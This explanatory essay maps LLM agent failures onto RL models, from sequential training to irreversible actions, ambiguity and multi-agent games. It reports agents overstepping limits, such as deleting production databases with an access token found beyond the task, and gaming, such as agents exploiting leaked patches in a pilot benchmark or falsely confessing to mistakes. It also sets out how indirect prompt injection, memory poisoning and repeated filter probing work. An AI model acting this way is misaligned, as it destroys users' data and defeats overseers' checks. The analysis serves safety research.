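Standard RL for agents treats each task as a separate episode. The policy gets no reward for leaving a tidy workspace behind, and it never has to decide whether to trust a script from last week. Froger and colleagues propose *Sequential RL* (Seq-RL), which gives it practice at both:

1. The untrained model works through tasks until it has built up a history of about 100,000 tokens. The software saves a snapshot of the whole session, mistakes included. Only about a quarter of these earlier tasks succeeded.
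2. The model continues from the snapshot with six more tasks. It does this eight times, and a GRPO-style method compares the attempts.
3. Each task's reward also depends a little on how the later ones go.

For task i, with its own score rᵢ, the reward is

Rᵢ = 0.85 · rᵢ + 0.15 · (average score of the later tasks)

The last task gets only its own score. Suppose the agent completes the first task with a careless script that makes all five later tasks fail. It earns 0.85 for that task instead of the 1 it would have earned if the later tasks had all succeeded.

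Froger and colleagues trained Muse Glimmer-30B on tasks similar to those in GAIA2. The table shows the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, a skill not included in the RL training.

| Training | Each issue alone | In sequence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| RL on single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| RL on single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
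| RL on six-task sequences, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Seq-RL cut the gap to 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 for ordinary single-task RL. But single-task RL that started each task after a long history cut it to 6.3, and a 0.3-point difference is far too small to be meaningful here. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from practice with long, messy histories, and rewarding the agent for its effect on later tasks added little. Training on sequences did reduce output tokens by 21 to 41% compared with single-task RL with the same long history.

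The model also improved more in training when tasks followed a long history. Its average training reward rose from 0.232 to 0.443, compared with a rise from 0.537 to 0.555 on the same tasks in isolation. The trained agent ran tests in about 2.7 turns per issue, up from 1.1 before training, so it seems to have regained the habit of checking its work.

It's unclear how much this would help the best models. Without resets, Muse Glimmer-30B lost 20 points, while none of the three larger models lost more than 6.3, so Muse Glimmer-30B had much more to regain.

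Removing resets between tasks can also expose faults in a benchmark. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a badly configured container left the correct patches in a hidden part of the code's history. The agents found the patches during early tasks and had a 100% success rate by the third task. This form of reward hacking never appeared when each task ran alone.

### Unfamiliar environments

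A deployed agent will also meet websites and tools it never saw in training. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well RL carries over to new environments. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested them in all five. The environments were a shopping site (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows the change in score, in points.

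| Trained on | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| **Average** | **+50.7** | **+3.3** | **+41.5** | **+3.4** |

The average gain in unfamiliar environments was less than a tenth of the gain in the familiar one, but scores fell in 12 of the 40 pairings of a trained model with a new environment. Transfer was best between similar tasks. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, apparently because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request.

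The worst case was the 7B model trained on BabyAI, whose WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having learned to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. That is plausible, since the RL-trained agent in the earlier ALFWorld tests also relied on such a list. But the same training nearly doubled the 3B model's WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list can't fully explain the drop.

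These are small models from 2024, and large developers train in far more than one environment. Xi and colleagues' own results suggest that this helps, since an agent trained in a second environment usually kept what it had learned in the first. For example, an agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training therefore works fairly well for environments a developer can foresee, and the difficulty is with those the developer can't.

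RL theorists model this problem with a *robust MDP*. Instead of one set of transition probabilities P, it has a whole set U of possible ones, and the aim is the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ]

J is the policy's expected return if the environment follows P. Suppose one way of booking a flight works 95% of the time on the current website but would work 40% of the time after a possible redesign, while another works 80% of the time now and would work 75% of the time after the redesign. The second is the robust choice because it works at least 75% of the time on either version. However, the first works more often on average unless the chance of a redesign is above 30%.

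The guarantee covers only the changes in U. An engineer can list those changes for a booking site with two known versions, but nobody can list them for an agent that works across the web. Making U very large doesn't solve the problem, because if U includes a website that rejects every command, every policy scores zero in the worst case and the model gives no basis for choosing between them.

An environment can also change during a task, as when a colleague edits a file that the agent has already read. Theorists can still bound regret in such a *non-stationary* MDP, but the bounds depend on the total amount of change, which an agent's developer rarely knows. Benchmarks have begun to cover such changes, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites several, including STALE, which tests whether agents can detect when their memories are no longer valid. GAIA2, which Froger and colleagues used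 to study something else, was also designed for changing environments.

### Actions that nobody can undo

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cost-reporting service AWS Cost Explorer reportedly went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers had let the coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent can delete an environment only if its permissions allow it.

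A better-documented case followed in April 2026, when a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. Abdelwahab describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to delete the storage volume. Railway's dashboard allowed users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API that the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

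Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware reported that it was restored "apparently in full". The OECD entry probably reflects early news reports.

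The usual formal model for avoiding harm is a *constrained MDP*. Alongside the reward, each action has a cost, and the agent maximizes reward subject to a limit d on expected cost:

maximize J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

If a wrongful deletion has a cost of 1 and the limit d on expected cost is 0.001 per session, an agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly deleting a customer's data in each session satisfies the constraint. Over a million sessions, it will wrongly delete data about 1,000 times.

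The limit has other weaknesses. It applies to the average over all sessions, so an agent that is perfectly safe for 99% of customers could still meet the limit while deleting data in one of every ten sessions for the other 1%. And if a risky shortcut raises the reward, the best policy under the constraint takes that shortcut as often as the limit permits.

A developer could set d to one in a million, but must then check that the agent meets that limit. If an agent deletes nothing in n independent sessions, we can be 95% confident that its true deletion rate is below about 3/n. A clean record on a benchmark with 300 tasks therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it's below one in a million takes about 3 million clean sessions, and they have to resemble the agent's real work.

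Only a small share of agent actions could cause this kind of harm, but the total number is large. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents. A Claude model, given each call without the rest of the session, classified 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible. Most of these were presumably intended, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic warns that reassuring averages can hide risky deployments.

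Irreversible actions are worse than ordinary mistakes because they limit what the agent can do afterwards. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that the cost of an early one includes the whole trajectory that follows. *Revisable by Design* (2026) turns part of this into a formal result. It considers an agent that learns partway through a task that some earlier action was wrong, and sorts actions by what can be done about them:

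| Action | Example | Cost of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a file | None |
| Has an exact inverse | Renaming a file | Usually small |
| Allows only compensation | Charging a customer, then refunding them with an apology | Always above zero |
| Allows no compensation | Deleting the only copy of a file | The damage is permanent |

The proposition is that no algorithm can avoid the losses in the last two rows once the agent has acted. This is nearly true by definition, but the paper goes too far when it adds that a better model or planner can't reduce these losses. A better planner might not delete the file, or might leave the deletion until last. The paper's practical advice to change the tools so that fewer actions fall in the last two rows is still good. Railway did this when it extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, which in RL terms changed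 the environment's transitions but not the agent's policy.

RL researchers had worked on the problem of irreversible actions before LLM agents existed. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites two examples. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained a robot to return to its starting state as well as do its task, and had it abandon an attempt when it predicted that it couldn't get back. Krakovna and colleagues instead penalized an agent for cutting off states it could otherwise have reached. Both methods require a good estimate of what can be undone. The PocketOS agent would have had to know that deleting a volume could be undone in the dashboard but not through the interface it was using.

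A harness can block certain actions until somebody confirms them, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgement. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested such a gate on agents that damage correct work when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. The gate blocked any destructive call until the agent cited evidence in the workspace or a user confirmed a second time. With GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses, it cut this over-correction by about 72%, though the agents still confessed to many mistakes they hadn't made.

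Gates also flag harmless runs. In one study cited by *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, generic safety rules flagged 29.3% of them. A user who has to confirm that many harmless runs may soon approve everything without looking.

### Wrong database, unclear request

Some destructive actions are reasonable given what the agent believes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for the test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a case involving junctions, which look like folders but are links to other folders. An agent that deletes what looks like a temporary copy may be deleting the original.

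These are failures of partial observability, and a POMDP describes them well. The hidden state includes which database the agent is connected to and where a link leads. An ambiguous request fits the same model, with the user's intention as the hidden state.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old copy of a database, and there are two candidates. Deleting the right one earns a reward of 1, and deleting the wrong one earns −100. Asking the user first reduces the reward by 0.1 and always gets a correct answer. If the agent is 90% sure which copy the user means, deleting that copy without asking earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 on average, while asking first earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The agent should ask unless it's more than 99.9% sure.

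The calculation depends on accurate probabilities and rewards. An agent that is 99.99% sure it's connected to the test database will go ahead, and if it's wrong, the theory won't prevent the mistake. The rewards in training may also differ from those in the calculation. Suppose the training environment has no user to answer questions, and gives a reward of 1 for deleting the right copy and 0 for anything else. If the agent is 90% sure which copy is right, its expected reward is 0.9 for acting and 0 for asking, so RL will train it to guess.

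Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents hold back when they should. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should do one task in each pair, but the other has a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction between two records, that means it should refuse or ask. An agent passes only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

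Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models did 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back in 59.1% of the cases where they shouldn't have acted. These models date from May 2026 or earlier, so the latest ones may do better. However, Liu and colleagues found that models that improved at doing tasks didn't reliably improve at holding back. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models got better at doing tasks but worse at holding back.

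| What the agent should notice | Average score on pairs |
|---|---|
| Its tools can't do the job | 67% |
| Two sources contradict each other | 28% |

In 74% of the failures where the problem only came to light during the task, a tool result had revealed it and the agent carried on regardless. A POMDP explains mistakes that come from missing evidence, so it doesn't explain why these agents failed to act on evidence they had.

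The models were also no more careful on tasks where a mistake would have real effects. Their answers counted as refusals 63% of the time on these tasks and 62% on tasks that only asked for a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. One would expect this from training that rewards finished tasks, though Liu and colleagues didn't test the cause.

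### Instructions hidden in web pages

A web page or email that an agent reads may contain instructions to do something other than its task, such as pass on private files. If the agent obeys, whoever wrote the instructions has taken over part of its behavior. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) explains that it matters more for agents than for chatbots because agents take in untrusted text from many sources and can act on it immediately.

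Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026. One way was to poison an agent's memory, which is especially troublesome in sessions without resets because text from one task can affect later ones. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, had also been using prompts to request local data and operating instructions from visiting agents. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against abuse and said in December that it would stop.

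When an attacker chooses what an agent observes, the closer model is a two-player game in which the agent's designer looks for the policy that does best against the worst attack. A POMDP is the wrong model because its observations depend on the state and the agent's action according to fixed probabilities, while an attacker can change the observations after seeing what works.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious texts. If the texts arrived at random, one in 100 would get through. But an attacker who can try 100 independent variations has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it against every agent with the same filter. A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks measures how often the filter fails on random texts, but provides little evidence of how well it withstands an attacker who can keep trying.

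Solving the game would guarantee protection only against the attacks it includes. Theorists can compute the best defence when there are few possible moves, but here the attacker can use any text that anyone could write. AgentDojo, which both *Can You Undo It?* and Liu and colleagues cite, tests agents on attacks and defences in realistic tasks, so tests at least cover this failure well. Limiting what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text is a more dependable protection, because the limit still holds when the filter fails.

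### Agents dealing with other agents

As more organizations deploy agents, agents from different organizations will meet more often. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a framework for deployments that cross organizational boundaries. We have much less evidence about these encounters than about deleted databases. OpenAI's agents acted as a group in the July 2026 break-in, but they all belonged to one company. The incident involving Alibaba Cloud's prompts is closer to a conflict between parties with different aims, although only one side was known to be an agent.

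The formal model is a *multi-agent game*, in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all the agents do. Suppose two companies' agents use the same overloaded booking service. Each can wait or keep retrying:

| | B waits | B retries |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| **A retries** | 4 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

Each agent earns more by retrying, whatever the other does. Both therefore retry and earn 1, when they could have earned 3. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*: neither agent can do better by changing its behavior alone. Theorists have proved that games with finitely many states and actions always have an equilibrium, at least with discounted rewards. They haven't proved that the equilibrium is a good one, or that agents trained separately will reach it.

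Two assumptions are particularly doubtful for LLM agents. The first is that other agents' behavior stays the same, which an ordinary MDP requires because it treats those agents as part of the environment. If the company running one of them updates its model overnight, the environment changes without notice. The second is that agents make independent mistakes. If two agents review a payment and each misses 10% of errors, only 1% of errors get past both when their mistakes are independent. That figure can be as high as 10% when the agents run on the same model and overlook the same things.

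Existing tests cover little of what happens when both sides learn and have different goals. The other players in Agentick's multi-agent tasks follow fixed scripts, and Choi and colleagues' delegation experiments involved cooperating peers.

### Naming a failure, predicting it and preventing it

| Failure | Closest formal model | What it guarantees | Assumption that fails in practice | Does a benchmark test it? |
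|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks spoil later ones | POMDP without resets | The full history is enough to choose the best action | The agent uses its history well | Yes: sequential GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro |
| Unfamiliar environment | Robust MDP | A minimum return in every environment in a chosen set | The set includes the environment the agent meets | Partly: transfer between known test environments |
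| Environment changes during the work | Non-stationary MDP | Limited regret if total change is limited | Somebody knows how much will change | Yes: GAIA2 and STALE |
| Irreversible damage | Constrained MDP | Average harm below a limit | A low average is safe enough, and the costs are known | Partly: benchmarks are too small to measure rare events |
| Wrong belief about the system | POMDP | The best action for a correct belief | The belief is correct | Partly: AgentAbstain's conflicting evidence |
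| Ambiguous request | POMDP with a hidden intention | The right time to ask, given correct rewards | Training rewards asking | Yes: AgentAbstain |
| Malicious instructions | Game against an attacker | The best result against the worst modelled attack | The model includes the real attacks | Yes: AgentDojo, for known kinds of attack |
| Conflict between agents | Multi-agent game | An equilibrium exists | The agents reach it, and it's a good one | Barely: mostly scripted or cooperative partners |

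Theorists can therefore name all of these failures, and they can predict the direction of some from the training objective alone. For example, an agent whose reward stops at the end of each task has no incentive to leave reliable scripts behind. An agent that gets no reward for asking questions will learn to guess, and one that is allowed to cause some harm will do so if that increases its reward.

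Theory and benchmarks can't yet predict the size of these effects, or sometimes even the sign. A developer couldn't have predicted from POMDP theory that DeepSeek v4 Pro would lose 5.9 points without resets while GPT-5.4 lost almost none, or that training on BabyAI would help a small model at shopping and badly hurt a larger one. Developers need to measure these effects by experimenting on the particular model and harness.

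Prevention depends mostly on limiting what the agent can do. If the PocketOS agent had found only a token without permission to delete volumes, it could not have used that token to delete one, whatever its policy. This guarantee comes from ordinary access control, and it holds only if the software enforces the token's permissions and the agent can't find a token with broader permissions elsewhere.

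If an agent does need dangerous permissions, an undo period can reduce the damage. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes data in one session out of 1,000, and owners notice and reverse 99% of the deletions in time. A million sessions would then cause about 10 permanent losses instead of 1,000. But this assumes that the safeguard still works when the agent fails, and the two failures may be linked. At Railway, the agent's deletion also made the backups look unavailable. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server erased months of work and the show couldn't air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

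Public incident reports are a poor guide to how often these failures happen. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, but even a perfect list wouldn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm. The rate would be one in 1,000 if the 188 cases came from 188,000 comparable sessions, and one in a million if they came from 188 million. Companies that run agents could estimate the rate from their own logs, especially if they also recorded the destructive calls that a gate or an undo period stopped.
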